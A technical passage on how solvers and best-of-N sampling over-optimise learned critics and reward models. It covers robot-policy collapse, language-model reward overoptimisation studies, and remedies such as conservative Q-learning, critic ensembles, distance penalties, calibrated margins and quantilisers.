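Such a curve can have more than one turning point, although Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that it has at most one, whatever the true reward. Suppose an action is worth 1 if its rank is between the 50th and 80th percentiles or in the top 1%, and 0 otherwise. The expected return is 0.31 for one sample, 0.41 for the best of 2, 0.20 for the best of 10 and 0.63 for the best of 100. An engineer who stopped at 10 would wrongly conclude that more search could only reduce the return.

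The opposite mistake is also easy to make. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse questions with a known right answer. Suppose right answers have the higher average score, but the scores of wrong answers vary more, and both follow normal distributions. Small N then favours right answers and very large N favours wrong ones. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest right one at roughly

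N = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

If the means are 2 points apart, this happens at about N = 7 when the standard deviations differ by 1, and at about N = 3,000 when they differ by 0.5. A test that stopped at N = 16 would detect the problem only in the first case.

### Gaps, distance and rare losses

Three further measurements help to explain the curves. The first is the optimality gap of every solve. If the solver often runs out of time, its actions may have lower estimated Q-values than the best of 256 samples, so the point marked "exact" on the plot may not represent the strongest search.

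Another check is how far the chosen actions lie from the data. Lin and colleagues define a region that should contain 95% of the actions of a policy trained to imitate the data, then count how many actions fall outside it. For the imitating policy itself, 6.8% did, compared with 16.8% and 31.3% for two policies trained with a critic. If the return falls as this fraction rises, the Q-function's errors on actions far from the data are a likely cause. But distance can't replace the return as a measure of performance. When Lin and colleagues varied how strongly a critic's training penalised unfamiliar actions, the setting that kept the most actions inside the region did not have the highest success rate.

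The average return can also hide rare large losses. Suppose a stronger search saves 20 dollars an hour in 999 hours out of 1,000 and causes 30,000 dollars of equipment damage in the remaining hour. It loses about 10 dollars an hour on average, yet a 200-hour test has an 82% chance of showing only savings. The engineer should report the worst outcomes separately and deliberately include difficult hours in the test, such as evening peaks with a low battery.

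### A robot policy that collapsed

Kim, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Adjoint Guidance Flow*, ran much of this test on pretrained robot policies. These policies take camera images and a written instruction, and output a short sequence of movements called a chunk. For each task, they trained a critic on episodes of the unmodified policy, then froze the critic. To make its estimates cautious, they averaged the estimates of ten networks and subtracted half the standard deviation.

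They then used the same critic in two main ways. One was best-of-N selection among whole chunks. The other was to use the critic's gradient to make small corrections while the policy was generating a single chunk. Their own method, Adjoint Guidance Flow, trains a small network to predict these corrections, so the robot doesn't need the critic at deployment.

MolmoAct2, a policy with 5.5 billion parameters, was tested on LIBERO-Pro, a set of simulated tasks in five conditions that include moved objects and changed surroundings. The unmodified policy succeeded 75.0% of the time. Small corrections raised success to between 76.0% and 76.2%, while choosing the best of 4 chunks reduced it to 4.3%.

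| Task suite | Unmodified policy | Best of 4 | Best of 8 | Best of 16 | Apparent advantage for N = 4, 8, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 75.4% | 10.4% | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.224, 0.344, 0.446 |
| Object | 83.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.218, 0.309, 0.359 |
| Spatial | 75.8% | 5.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.253, 0.363, 0.438 |
| LIBERO-10 | 65.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.105, 0.137, 0.166 |

The apparent advantage is the estimate for the chosen chunk minus the average estimate for the candidates. On the Object suite, it rose by 65% when the number of candidates went from 4 to 16, while success fell. The fall in success is the evidence of over-optimisation. The apparent advantage would grow with more candidates for any critic, good or bad, because the maximum of more numbers tends to be higher. With normally distributed estimates, it would rise by 72%.

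Best-of-N did not collapse on the paper's other two robot models.

| Policy and tasks | Unmodified policy | Best-of-N | N chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, LIBERO Goal | 76.6% | 78.0% | 8 |
| SmolVLA, LIBERO Object | 89.6% | 90.6% | 8 |
| SmolVLA, LIBERO Spatial | 71.6% | 71.2% | 4 |
| SmolVLA, LIBERO-10 | 33.6% | 33.6% | 4 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 44.0% | 45.6% | 4 |

Kim and colleagues tried N = 4, 8 and 16 samples and reported the best result for each suite, which makes the method look slightly better than it is. Even so, taking more samples helped little. In three of the five suites, neither 8 nor 16 samples did better than 4.

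### What could cause so large a fall

Kim and colleagues attribute the collapse to over-optimisation. In their account, small corrections stay near the policy's usual actions, where the critic has enough data, while best-of-N increasingly selects unusual chunks whose value the critic overestimates.

Rare chunks can't be the whole explanation, though. If the critic had ranked the candidates at random, success would have stayed near 75%, so it must have consistently scored harmful chunks higher. If an episode fails only when the robot executes a single fatal chunk, and the policy proposes one with the same small probability every time, then even a critic that always picked an available fatal chunk would lower the success rate only from p to p⁴, because the robot avoids failure at each step only if all four candidates are safe. In undisturbed scenes, the unmodified policy succeeded 97.2% of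 the time, so such a critic would have reduced success to 89% (0.972⁴), but the measured rate was 8.2%.

The harm therefore probably built up over many decisions. The critic may have given the highest scores to chunks that were fairly common and harmless on their own, such as slightly slow movements, but that together made the robot run out of time or reach positions that neither the policy nor the critic was trained on. This would still be over-optimisation of a flawed critic, but at N = 4 it wouldn't depend on finding rare actions. A test could check this by using the critic to choose only one chunk and the unmodified policy for the rest of the episode.

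Another possible cause is inconsistency between successive chunks. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) points out that nothing forces a new chunk to agree with the one before it, so the movement can jump where they meet. If one chunk starts to move the arm left around an obstacle and the next moves it right, the robot may hit the obstacle, even though either plan would have worked on its own.

Several findings count against this explanation. The unmodified policy has the same weakness if it draws each chunk independently, so the explanation only works if the critic makes disagreements between chunks more common. SmolVLA also executed 10 movements per chunk, the same number as MolmoAct2, and did not collapse. In *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, the best of 16 chunks did better than the best of 4 with the same critic, although the datasets were very large,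 with 100 million transitions. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) reports that policies which chose a new action at every step, from a slightly old observation, did as well on LIBERO tasks as policies that executed whole chunks. Consistency within a chunk was therefore unnecessary in that experiment, but no critic was selecting actions. Measuring the jumps between chunks for each N would test the explanation directly.

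The MolmoAct2 set-up may also have a fault of its own. Kim and colleagues checked that best-of-N used the right critic, ranked the candidates in the right direction and drew them independently. But retraining the policy towards high estimates also lowered MolmoAct2's success, to about 56%, while the same method improved SmolVLA on three of its four suites. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to unstable training of such a large model, but a particularly poor critic for MolmoAct2 would explain both failures.

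The reported results don't include N = 2 or 3, or anything above 16. They also don include N = 1 run through the best-of-N program, or a random choice among four candidates, either of which would help to rule out a software fault. The small corrections raised success by only about one percentage point, so they don't show that the critic was accurate near the policy's actions. The experiment is strong evidence that a critic can become harmful after very little search, but much weaker evidence about why.

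### Sweeps with fixed datasets

Lin and colleagues ran a similar test on robot tasks with fixed datasets. They trained one policy only to imitate the data, trained the critic separately, froze both, and varied N. The table shows success rates for a task where a robot arm moves two cubes, with two critics, and for a puzzle task.

| N | Cubes, IQL critic | Cubes, transitive critic | Puzzle, IQL critic |
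|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 69.3% | 19.5% | 32.0% |
| 4 | 77.1% | 26.1% | 64.4% |
| 8 | 69.3% | 18.7% | 75.6% |
| 16 | 68.8% | 11.7% | 78.2% |
| 32 | 62.4% | 11.2% | 76.4% |

IQL (implicit Q-learning) trains the critic without maximising over actions missing from the data. On the cube task, success peaked at N = 4 with both critics and then fell, but choosing the best of 32 proposals still did far better than using a single one. On the puzzle, success peaked at N = 16, and the drop afterwards is small enough to be chance. The best N for one task therefore may not suit another. Lin and colleagues attribute the decline to proposals outside the data, which become more numerous as N grows. This is plausible, but their distance measurements come from comparing trained policies, not from this sweep.

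Training a policy network harder against a critic can have the same effect. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, varied the weight on the critic's estimates relative to staying close to the data. Across nine simulated movement tasks, the average score was 66.6 at low weights, 41.9 at intermediate weights and 19.3 at high ones. The policy also supplied actions for the critic's training targets, so changing the weight changed the critic too. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with IQL critics, whose training doesn't depend on the policy. The gains from following the critic again disappeared at the highest weight, so the decline can occur without a change in the critic.

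### Language-model reward models

Much of the theory of over-optimisation comes from research on language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the standard experiment. It used one reward model as the "gold" standard in place of human judgement and trained other reward models on its preferences. Selecting answers more strongly with the trained models raised the gold score at first and then lowered it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites later work in which combining several reward models reduced over-optimisation but didn't remove it.

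Khalaf and colleagues used the same design, with 12,600 answers to each of 800 questions. To imitate disagreement between human judges, they reversed a quarter of the training preferences in some runs. Some of the resulting reward models produced the familiar rise and fall. Others disagreed with the gold model so badly that it was best not to use them.

Yano and colleagues generated 10,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics and programming problems and judged them by whether they were correct. They separately report the problems on which over-optimisation occurred.

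| Reward model | All problems, N = 32 | All problems, N = 8,192 | Over-optimised problems, N = 32 | Over-optimised problems, N = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Allen Institute, 8 billion parameters | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

The last two columns cover problems selected because stronger search made results worse, so the decline there is expected. But the overall average rose throughout, so anyone looking only at that average would have missed the decline. Similarly, a decline during the evening peaks at the power site might not show up in an average over all hours.

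These results don't transfer directly to control, because a controller selects actions repeatedly and each choice changes the states it faces next. A language model's answer is usually selected once, so a bad choice affects only that answer. This difference may be why the robot policy collapsed at N = 4, while the language models' average accuracy was still rising at N = 8,192.

### Testing without a simulator

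Some sites can test the solver's actions by replaying their records. At the power site, demand and sunshine don't depend on what the operator does, so a program can take a recorded day, apply the solver's actions, and calculate the cost from the known fuel curves and battery losses. The calculated cost is only as accurate as those formulas, and replay doesn't work for a robot or a patient, whose response depends on the action.

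Off-policy evaluation estimates the return of a new decision rule from records of an old one. The basic method gives each recorded return the weight

(probability of the recorded action under the new rule) / (probability under the old rule)

This requires an old controller that chose its actions with some randomness and known probabilities. If the new rule is best-of-N from that controller, the weight for a single decision is N u^(N−1), where u again measures how highly the critic ranks the recorded action. For N = 4, 1,000 recorded decisions give about as much information as 440 direct trials by a standard rule of thumb, so the single-decision test is practical.

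Whole days are much harder to evaluate because the weights for all 24 decisions multiply. Matching one day of direct trial takes about 1,000 recorded days with N = 2 and about 400 million with N = 4. The method fails for an exact solver with continuous actions, because the recorded action almost never equals the solver's, so nearly every weight is zero.

An engineer can instead train a second critic on the records to evaluate the solver's decisions. If the two critics learn from records of different days, a large disagreement between them reveals some random errors. But both critics may overvalue the same off-data action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a fixed dataset can't correct this error.

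Running the solver in parallel while the existing controller still chooses the actions is safe and catches many practical faults. The engineer can measure solve times and optimality gaps, count the hours with no feasible action, and see how far the solver's actions differ from the controller's. Operators can examine the largest differences. This test can't measure the return of an action that nobody carried out, and it covers only the states that the existing controller reaches. For example, the solver's actions might have emptied the battery by evening when the controller's did not.

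Testing this ultimately requires carrying out some of the actions, and Kim and colleagues' trial on a real robot is a good model for doing so with few attempts. They ran each method from the same 75 starting arrangements, using a camera image to put the objects back in the same places. The unmodified policy succeeded in 66.7% of attempts and Adjoint Guidance Flow in 84.0%. Adjoint Guidance Flow succeeded in 17 cases where the unmodified policy failed, and the reverse happened in 4. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur 0.7% of the time.

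A power site can't repeat the same day with a different controller, so it needs more data. Suppose daily costs vary with a standard deviation of 1,500 dollars and the engineer wants to detect a difference of 500 dollars. A trial that randomly assigned a controller to each day would need about 140 days per controller for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If accounting for weather and demand reduces the standard deviation to 500 dollars, 16 days per controller are enough.

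Trials of this size can easily miss rare disasters. Even 75 attempts without a serious accident are compatible with an accident rate of almost 4%. It is therefore sensible to start with a weak search, such as the best of 2, during hours when a mistake would do little harm, and to strengthen it only while the return does not fall. A fall in return is a good reason to stop, but success with the best of 16 doesn't show that an exact solver would be safe, because the solver can choose actions that the policy would never have proposed.

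## Limiting how far the solver can exploit errors

An engineer can reduce the damage from overestimated actions by changing the critic's estimates, the solver's objective, the feasible set, the rule for choosing among high-valued actions, or the data. The small example network is a simple test of each remedy. Its training data cover actions from 0 to 5 and the best action is 3, but an exact solver picks 10, which has an estimated value of 6 and a true value of −4.

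### Two critics that evaluate each other's choices

Double Q-learning trains two Q-functions, and each one evaluates the actions that the other selects. The target for Q₁ is

y = r + γ Q₂(s′, a*), where a* maximises Q₁(s′, a′)

and Q₂ learns from the same formula with the roles reversed. When an operator picks among three equally good schedules using Q₁, the winner's Q₁ estimate is too high by 0.85σ on average. If the two critics' errors are independent, its Q₂ estimate is right on average, because Q₂'s error played no part in the choice.

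CAQL avoids training a second critic by using the target network as Q₂. The Atari program Double DQN does the same, and Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that it still overestimated in 56 of 57 games, because a recent copy of a network repeats most of its errors. They then trained two Q-functions as separate outputs of one network, on different batches of data, which reduced overestimation in 42 games and gave better results in 47. Less overestimation doesn't guarantee better decisions, since two fully separate networks often underestimated, and their overall advantage over Double DQN was 23%, compared with 31% for the shared network.

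When a solver computes the training targets, Double Q-learning need not require more solves if each critic learns half as often, as in those experiments. But it corrects only the targets. A deployed solver that maximises Q₁ still picks the action that Q₁ overvalues, and neither critic has learned anything about actions missing from both datasets.

### The lowest of several estimates

An ensemble of K critics can protect the final choice as well. The solver maximises the lowest of their estimates:

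maximise t subject to t ≤ Qᵢ(s, a) for every i, with a in F(s)

Maximising t raises it to the smallest Qᵢ, so encoding the minimum adds no 0-1 variables. Fang and Serra suggest averaging the networks' outputs instead, which also keeps the objective linear.

The earlier case can be used to compare the two. A familiar action is worth 1, and the critics estimate it exactly. Many unfamiliar actions are worth 0, and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the critics' errors are independent, the expected realised returns are as follows.

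| What the solver maximises | 100 unfamiliar actions | 1,000 unfamiliar actions |
|---|---|---|
| One critic | 0.10 | Almost 0 |
| Average of two | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Minimum of two | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Average of four | Almost 1 | 0.97 |
| Minimum of four | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |

The minimum works better here because a low estimate from one critic is enough to reject an action. It also rejects more good actions. An unfamiliar action with a true value of 1.3 is chosen over the familiar one 73% of the time with one critic, but only 28% of the time with the minimum of four.

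Taking the lowest of several critics' estimates relies on the critics' errors being independent. Suppose two critics have the form of the example network but different weights w on the third unit, which the data cannot correct. Each critic's estimate at action 10 is 5w − 4. If the weights are 2 and 0.5, the lower estimate is −1.5 and the solver returns 3. If they are 2 and 1.8, the lower estimate is 5 and the solver still returns 10. Adding critics helps only if at least one of them happens to give a low estimate for an action that the others overestimate.

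Critics with the same architecture and the same gaps in their data tend to make the same mistakes. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that TD3 also trains both critics on the same batches towards the same target. If half of the error variance is common to all critics, averaging any number of them reduces the variance no more than averaging two independent critics would. The MolmoAct2 collapse occurred even though the critic was an ensemble of ten networks.

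Each critic adds its whole network to the integer program. The power site's critic has 192 units that may each need a 0-1 variable, so five such critics would have 960.

In *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, Özalp (2026) objects to penalising disagreement between critics, because disagreement marks the actions that a learner should try. This objection matters less for a system that learns from fixed records and can't explore. Instead of several critics, Özalp proposes one that predicts a mean μ and a spread σ for the one-step training target, and uses μ − βσ as the cautious estimate in training. A solver could maximise the same quantity with only one network in the program, if the network's last layer outputs μ and σ directly. However, σ measures randomness in the targets, and nothing in the data makes it large for untried actions.

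### Training the critic to be cautious

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), published in 2020, lowers the estimates of actions that the data don't support. For each recorded state s and action a_data, it adds a term to the training loss:

α × ( log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_data) )

The sum covers all allowed actions, so the highest estimates dominate it. Reducing the loss lowers those estimates and raises the recorded action's estimate.

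Unlike the ordinary loss, the CQL term can change w in the example network, because its sum includes actions above 5. With whole-number actions, the other weights held fixed, α = 1 and a step size of 0.1, two updates lower w from 2 to about 1.3. The solver returns 10 only when w is above 1.4, so it now returns 3.

CQL adds no variables or constraints to the integer program, which makes it attractive when there is little time to solve it. With continuous actions, though, training has to approximate the sum over actions in CQL's penalty by sampling, and the samples may miss a narrow peak that an exact solver will find. An engineer could add the solver's action to the samples, but this requires one solve per training state.

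The CQL term would have lowered w in the same way if action 10 had really been worth 6. Conservative training lowers the estimated values of undiscovered improvements along with those of overestimated actions, and α only sets how much it lowers both relative to recorded actions.

### Penalties in the objective

The engineer can also leave the critic alone and subtract a penalty for leaving the data:

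maximise Q(a) − λ · max(0, a − 5)

At a = 10 this objective equals 6 − 5λ, and at a = 3 it is still 3, so the solver switches from 10 to 3 once λ exceeds 0.6. The program needs one continuous variable d, with d ≥ a − 5 and d ≥ 0, and the term −λd in the objective.

A weight that is safe for one feasible set may be too small for another. If the upper limit on a rises from 10 to 20, the estimate at the limit becomes 16 and the threshold for λ rises to 0.87. A system with λ = 0.7 would then choose 20, where the true value is −14.

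Real data rarely have such a simple boundary. HOFLON, which Durkin and colleagues published in October 2025 for starting up and adjusting chemical plants, learns a measure of distance instead. It maximises

Q(s, a) − λ₁ φ(s, a) − λ₂ ‖a − a_prev‖²

where a_prev is the previous action. The λ₂ term discourages abrupt changes, which wear out equipment. To compute φ, an autoencoder compresses the state and action into four numbers and then tries to reconstruct them. It has practised only on recorded pairs, so it usually reconstructs unusual ones badly, and φ is the squared reconstruction error.

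The critic is a set of boosted decision trees fitted to the returns in the plant's records, without bootstrapping. Maximising it therefore gives only one round of improvement over the old controllers.

Durkin and colleagues tested HOFLON on two simulated plants, each with 100 recorded runs by simple feedback controllers with randomly varied settings. On the first, HOFLON started up a polymer reactor that could overheat, adjusting a chemical feed and the coolant temperature every half hour. On the second, it used four controls to switch a paper machine from making paper of 64 grams per square metre to paper of 102.

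They compared it with implicit Q-learning (IQL), which fits a state value V(s) to the recorded actions with the loss

|τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

and 1(u < 0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.9, a V that is too low costs nine times as much as one that is equally far too high, so V approaches the value of the best recorded actions. A policy then imitates those actions.

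In each plant, HOFLON earned a higher average reward over 100 test runs than IQL did, and more than the best recorded run. On the paper machine, it controlled ash and moisture much better but the paper's weight slightly worse. These results are useful, but neither IQL nor the best recorded run is a very demanding benchmark. On the reactor, IQL did worse than the controllers that had produced the data. Those controllers ran with their settings scaled to between 30% and 100% of the base values, so even the best recorded run may have been far from what a well-tuned controller could do.

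HOFLON uses an inexact solver that runs two local searches from the previous action, plus a coarse global scan on the reactor. It takes about a quarter of a second per reactor decision, and none of the searches proves a bound. Some of the system's good behaviour may come from this weak search, which is less likely than an exact one to find a distant error that outweighs the penalty. An exact solver with the same weights could therefore do worse. It would also have to solve a very large program, since the reactor's critic has 1,600 trees with up to 256 leaves each. The autoencoder would need piecewise-linear units in place of its smooth ones.

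Choosing the weights is difficult without trials. We can calculate the threshold of 0.6 in the example because we know which estimates are wrong. Durkin and colleagues used λ₁ = 0.08 for the reactor and 0.45 for the paper machine, and warn that a larger weight can hide overestimation but also discourage useful new actions. Published results may make the choice look easier than it is. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that methods meant to learn from fixed records have often relied on extensive, undocumented trials in the live environment to choose such settings.

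### Keeping actions near the data

A large enough error can outweigh any penalty, but it can't outweigh a constraint. The simplest data-based constraint that Fang and Serra mention allows only weighted averages of recorded points:

(s, a) = Σⱼ wⱼ (sⱼ, aⱼ), with wⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wⱼ = 1

In the example, this restricts a to between 0 and 5, and the solver returns 3. The constraints are linear and need no 0-1 variables, though they add one continuous variable per record. However, a weighted average of recorded actions can be unlike any of them. If operators have only ever charged or discharged the battery at 80 kW, the constraints also allow leaving it idle.

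A stricter rule requires the action to be close to at least one recorded action. The engineer could find the 20 recorded hours most similar to the current one and allow each control to differ by at most 10 kW from its setting in one of those hours. For each control, the constraints are

−10 − M(1 − zⱼ) ≤ a − aⱼ ≤ 10 + M(1 − zⱼ), with Σⱼ zⱼ = 1

where each zⱼ is 0 or 1 and M is a big-M constant. This adds 20 integer variables, but the narrower action ranges may make many of the critic's own integer variables unnecessary.

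Strictly confining the solver to a region near the data can conflict with the physical limits. If demand is 50 kW higher than in any similar recorded hour, there may be no action in that region that meets it. The engineer should then keep the power balance as a strict constraint and let the solver leave the region at a high penalty.

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), from 2019, instead trains a generative model to propose actions like those recorded for the current state, then picks the one with the highest Q-value. A solver can search the same model if its decoder, the part that turns a short code into an action, is a ReLU network. The program then includes the decoder's units as well as the critic's, and the solver chooses a code from a small box around zero. The decoder can still produce actions unlike any in the data, particularly near the edge of the box. Durkin and colleagues note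 that such methods can also be strict enough to block useful improvements.

### A calibrated margin for learned limits

Some limits are known only from measurements, such as the lowest product flow that a reactor will deliver at given settings. If a solver optimises over a learned model of the limit, it tends to pick settings where the model is too optimistic. Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, add a margin based on the model's past errors:

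1. Train a model ĥ to predict the measured quantity y.
2. Train another model û to predict the size of ĥ's error.
3. On N records held back from training, compute the scores |ĥ − y| / û.
4. Find q, the score that a fraction (1 − α)(1 + 1/N) of these records do not exceed. With N = 200 and α = 0.1, this is the 181st smallest score.
5. If the limit is a minimum, require ĥ(x) − q·û(x) ≥ limit in the integer program.

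The program needs only two models, however many records there are. The theorem published in June 2025 guarantees that any solution that satisfies the program's constraints also satisfies the true limit with probability at least 1 − α.

The guarantee has two main assumptions. First, the calibration records and the new point are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Second, among settings that truly satisfy the limit, whether a setting passes the program's test is independent of whether the interval ĥ ± q·û contains its true value.

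Calibration alone gives only the weaker result that, with α = 0.1, at most 10% of unacceptable settings pass the test. If 900 of 1,000 possible settings are unacceptable, up to 90 of them could pass. In that case, 47% of the settings available to the solver would break the limit even if all 100 acceptable settings passed too. An unacceptable setting can pass only when its interval misses the true value, so among those settings, passing the test is far from independent of whether the interval misses. Ovalle and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption could fail and call it an unavoidable compromise.

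The method nevertheless worked well in tests. In 100 reactor-design problems with randomly drawn costs, it met the 90% target with every type of model. A single network without a margin missed it, and ensembles came close only when their members were neural networks. The margin made the objective about 7% worse on average, but solving was about a hundred times faster than with ensembles. In a problem of choosing palatable food baskets, only the calibrated version met the target, and the objectives differed by about 1%.

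An engineer could apply the same margin to a critic by maximising Q(s, a) − q·û(s, a), with recorded returns in place of y. This would protect against noisy estimates within the data, but not against the error in the example. The network fits the data perfectly from 0 to 5, so û is trained on errors of zero. It probably predicts something near zero even at 10, so the solver would still choose 10. A calibrated margin therefore needs a separate constraint that keeps the solver near the data.

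### Choosing less greedily

A system can choose actions at random, favouring those with high estimates, instead of always taking the highest. A softmax rule chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)), where a larger β makes the choice greedier. With whole-number actions from 0 to 10 and β = 1, softmax on the example network picks 10 about 60% of the time, and the average true value of its choices is −3.1. Picking uniformly at random would give −0.1, so randomness alone does not protect the system when most of the high estimates are wrong.

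The rule becomes safer if it starts from the actions that a trusted policy ν usually takes, with probabilities proportional to

ν(a) exp(β Q(s, a))

Choi and colleagues explain that this is the best trade-off between a high estimate and closeness to ν, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the example, if ν is centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 1, the chance of choosing an action above 5 changes as follows.

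| β | Chance of an action above 5 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.9% |
| 5 | 0.35% |
| 7 | 12% |
| 8 | 62% |
| 9 | 96% |

As β increases, the rule gets safer up to a point and then fails abruptly, because the exponential eventually outweighs any fixed low probability under ν. An engineer who raised β from 1 to 5 without trouble would have little warning of this failure.

A quantiliser limits how far the solver can exploit the critic's errors, and this limit doesn't depend on the size of the critic's estimates. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines a quantiliser as drawing from the top fraction q of a base distribution, ranked by expected utility. Here the base distribution is ν and the critic provides the ranking, so a quantiliser with q = 0.01 draws from the best-ranked 1% of what the policy would normally do.

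Restricting the draw to a fraction q multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q. If the usual policy causes serious damage once in 100,000 hours, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 does so at most once in 1,000 hours from the same states, however badly the critic ranks actions. Best-of-N sampling has the same property with N in place of 1/q. In the example, an exact solver always chooses an action above 7. ν produces such an action about three times in 100,000 draws, so a quantiliser with q = 0.1 does so at most about three times in 10,000.

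*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses a similar rule for an agent that can stay in any state but observes the wrong reward in a few of them. The agent picks at random among the states whose observed reward is at least δ. Suppose 1% of states have a wrong observed reward and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The best threshold is then δ = 0.9. If at least a tenth of all states reach it, the agent picks a state with a wrong reward at most 10% of the time, so its average true reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The bound gives no useful guarantee if the states with wrong rewards are as numerous as the states above the threshold. This would happen in the earlier example if the base distribution were uniform from 0 to 10, because every action in the top tenth would be overvalued.

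Quantilisers need only samples from ν and the critic's estimate for each, so they don't require an integer program. Like other sampling methods, they work poorly for dispatch because most samples would violate the power balance.

### Small steps from the current policy

A solver can also search only near the current policy's action, for example by maximising

Q(s, a) − ‖a − ν(s)‖² / (2h)

where a smaller h means a smaller step. From ν = 3 in the example, the solver stays at 3 until h exceeds about 8.2 and then jumps to 10. The squared term makes this a mixed-integer quadratic program. Limiting each control to within r of its current value keeps the program linear and usually makes it faster. With r = 1 the action lies between 2 and 4, so the third unit is always off and needs no 0-1 variable.

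Small steps limit how fast a policy moves but not how far it eventually goes. With r = 1, an action that starts at 6 increases by 1 each step and reaches 10 after four steps, while one that starts at 3 stays at 3 however many steps are taken.

In September 2026, Choi and colleagues proved a bound for repeated steps with a fixed critic. Let F be the average true value of a policy's actions over the recorded states. After K steps from π₀ to π_K,

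F(π_K) − F(π₀) ≥ Σ d(π_k, π_{k−1})² / (2h_k) − Σ ξ_k − 2ε

Here d is the average distance that a step moves the policy, ξ_k is how far the policy from step k may fall short of the previous policy on that step's objective, and ε is the largest error in the critic's average estimate for any policy along the way. Suppose four steps each contribute 5 dollars through the distance term and each may fall short by 1 dollar. The bound then guarantees a gain of at least 10 dollars if ε is 3 dollars, but allows a loss of up to 4 dollars if ε is 10 dollars.

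The critic's error counts only once in the bound, however many steps the policy takes, because the critic stays the same. But ε covers every policy visited, so it grows if the steps reach overvalued actions. An exact solver can make ξ_k zero, but it can't reduce ε. The bound covers only the recorded states, not new ones the policy leads to.

Their experiments suggest that small steps help in practice. Splitting one update into four smaller ones with the same total weight on the critic raised the average score on the same nine movement tasks from 41.9 to 79.9 at intermediate weights and from 19.3 to 41.4 at high ones. However, the critic was still learning in these runs, and its targets used actions from the policy after the first small step. The average score was about the same when the later policies were anchored to that first policy instead of to their predecessors. Much of the gain may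 therefore come from training the critic on actions closer to the data. With IQL critics, longer chains of steps helped on some tasks but collapsed on two where a single step still worked well.

### Trying the actions and retraining

All these remedies work around the critic's errors, but carrying out the solver's action, recording the result and retraining the critic can correct them. In the example, one trial at 10 returns −4. Training on this result moves w towards its correct value of 0, which improves every estimate above 5. A larger critic has many separate errors, so the solver may move to another overvalued action after each correction, and the process usually takes several rounds.

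Fang and Serra measure the optimisation bias, which is the estimated value of the chosen solution minus its true value. In their advertising problem, the bias was typically positive and tended to shrink as the networks grew. An engineer can track it after each round of retraining. If the true value of an exact solver's action matches the critic's estimate, any better action must be one that the critic underestimates, because no allowed action has a higher estimate. Further rounds won't find that action without some random trials, because the solver never selects actions with low estimates.

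A simulator is the natural place for this because bad actions there waste only computing time. The solver will then start to exploit errors in the simulator, so a few checks against the real system are still necessary.

On a working site, the same correction can be expensive. Suppose an overvalued battery setting loses 300 dollars each time, and a day's cost varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1,500 dollars. Measuring the setting's value with a standard error of 150 dollars takes 100 trials and costs 30,000 dollars. In a chemical reactor, a single trial might cause overheating, and a trial on a patient cannot be repeated under the same conditions.

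Trust-region methods are a compromise. They optimise within a small region, measure the result, refit the model there and adjust the region. Ovalle and colleagues describe these methods but note that they typically assume noise-free measurements, differentiable models and direct access to the true system.

### Matching the remedy to the situation

| Situation | Suitable remedy | Good unfamiliar actions it gives up |
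|---|---|---|
| An accurate simulator is available | Try the solver's actions and retrain | Those the critic undervalues, unless random trials find them |
| The records contain varied actions but noisy returns | Minimum over separately trained critics | Those that even one critic undervalues |
| The program must stay small | Conservative training | Those whose estimates training has lowered |
| The records cover a narrow routine | Constraint to a region around the data | Everything outside the region |
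| Operators can review unusual proposals | Distance penalty | Those whose estimated gain is smaller than the penalty |
| A limit is known only from measurements | Calibrated margin, within the data | Those close to the limit or hard to predict |
| Rare actions could cause severe harm | Quantiliser over a trusted policy | Almost everything the policy rarely does |
| The site can change gradually and measure each change | Small steps, with retraining between them | Better actions beyond a dip in value |

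Several of these methods work well together. At the power site, the engineer could sensibly start by restricting the solver to a strict region around recorded dispatches and having it maximise the minimum of two or three critics there. The region protects against errors that the critics share, and the minimum reduces the remaining noise. The engineer can then widen the region gradually, trying some of the newly allowed actions in low-risk hours and retraining the critics before each further widening. The rate at which the site can test new actions then limits how quickly the solver can use good unfamiliar ones.
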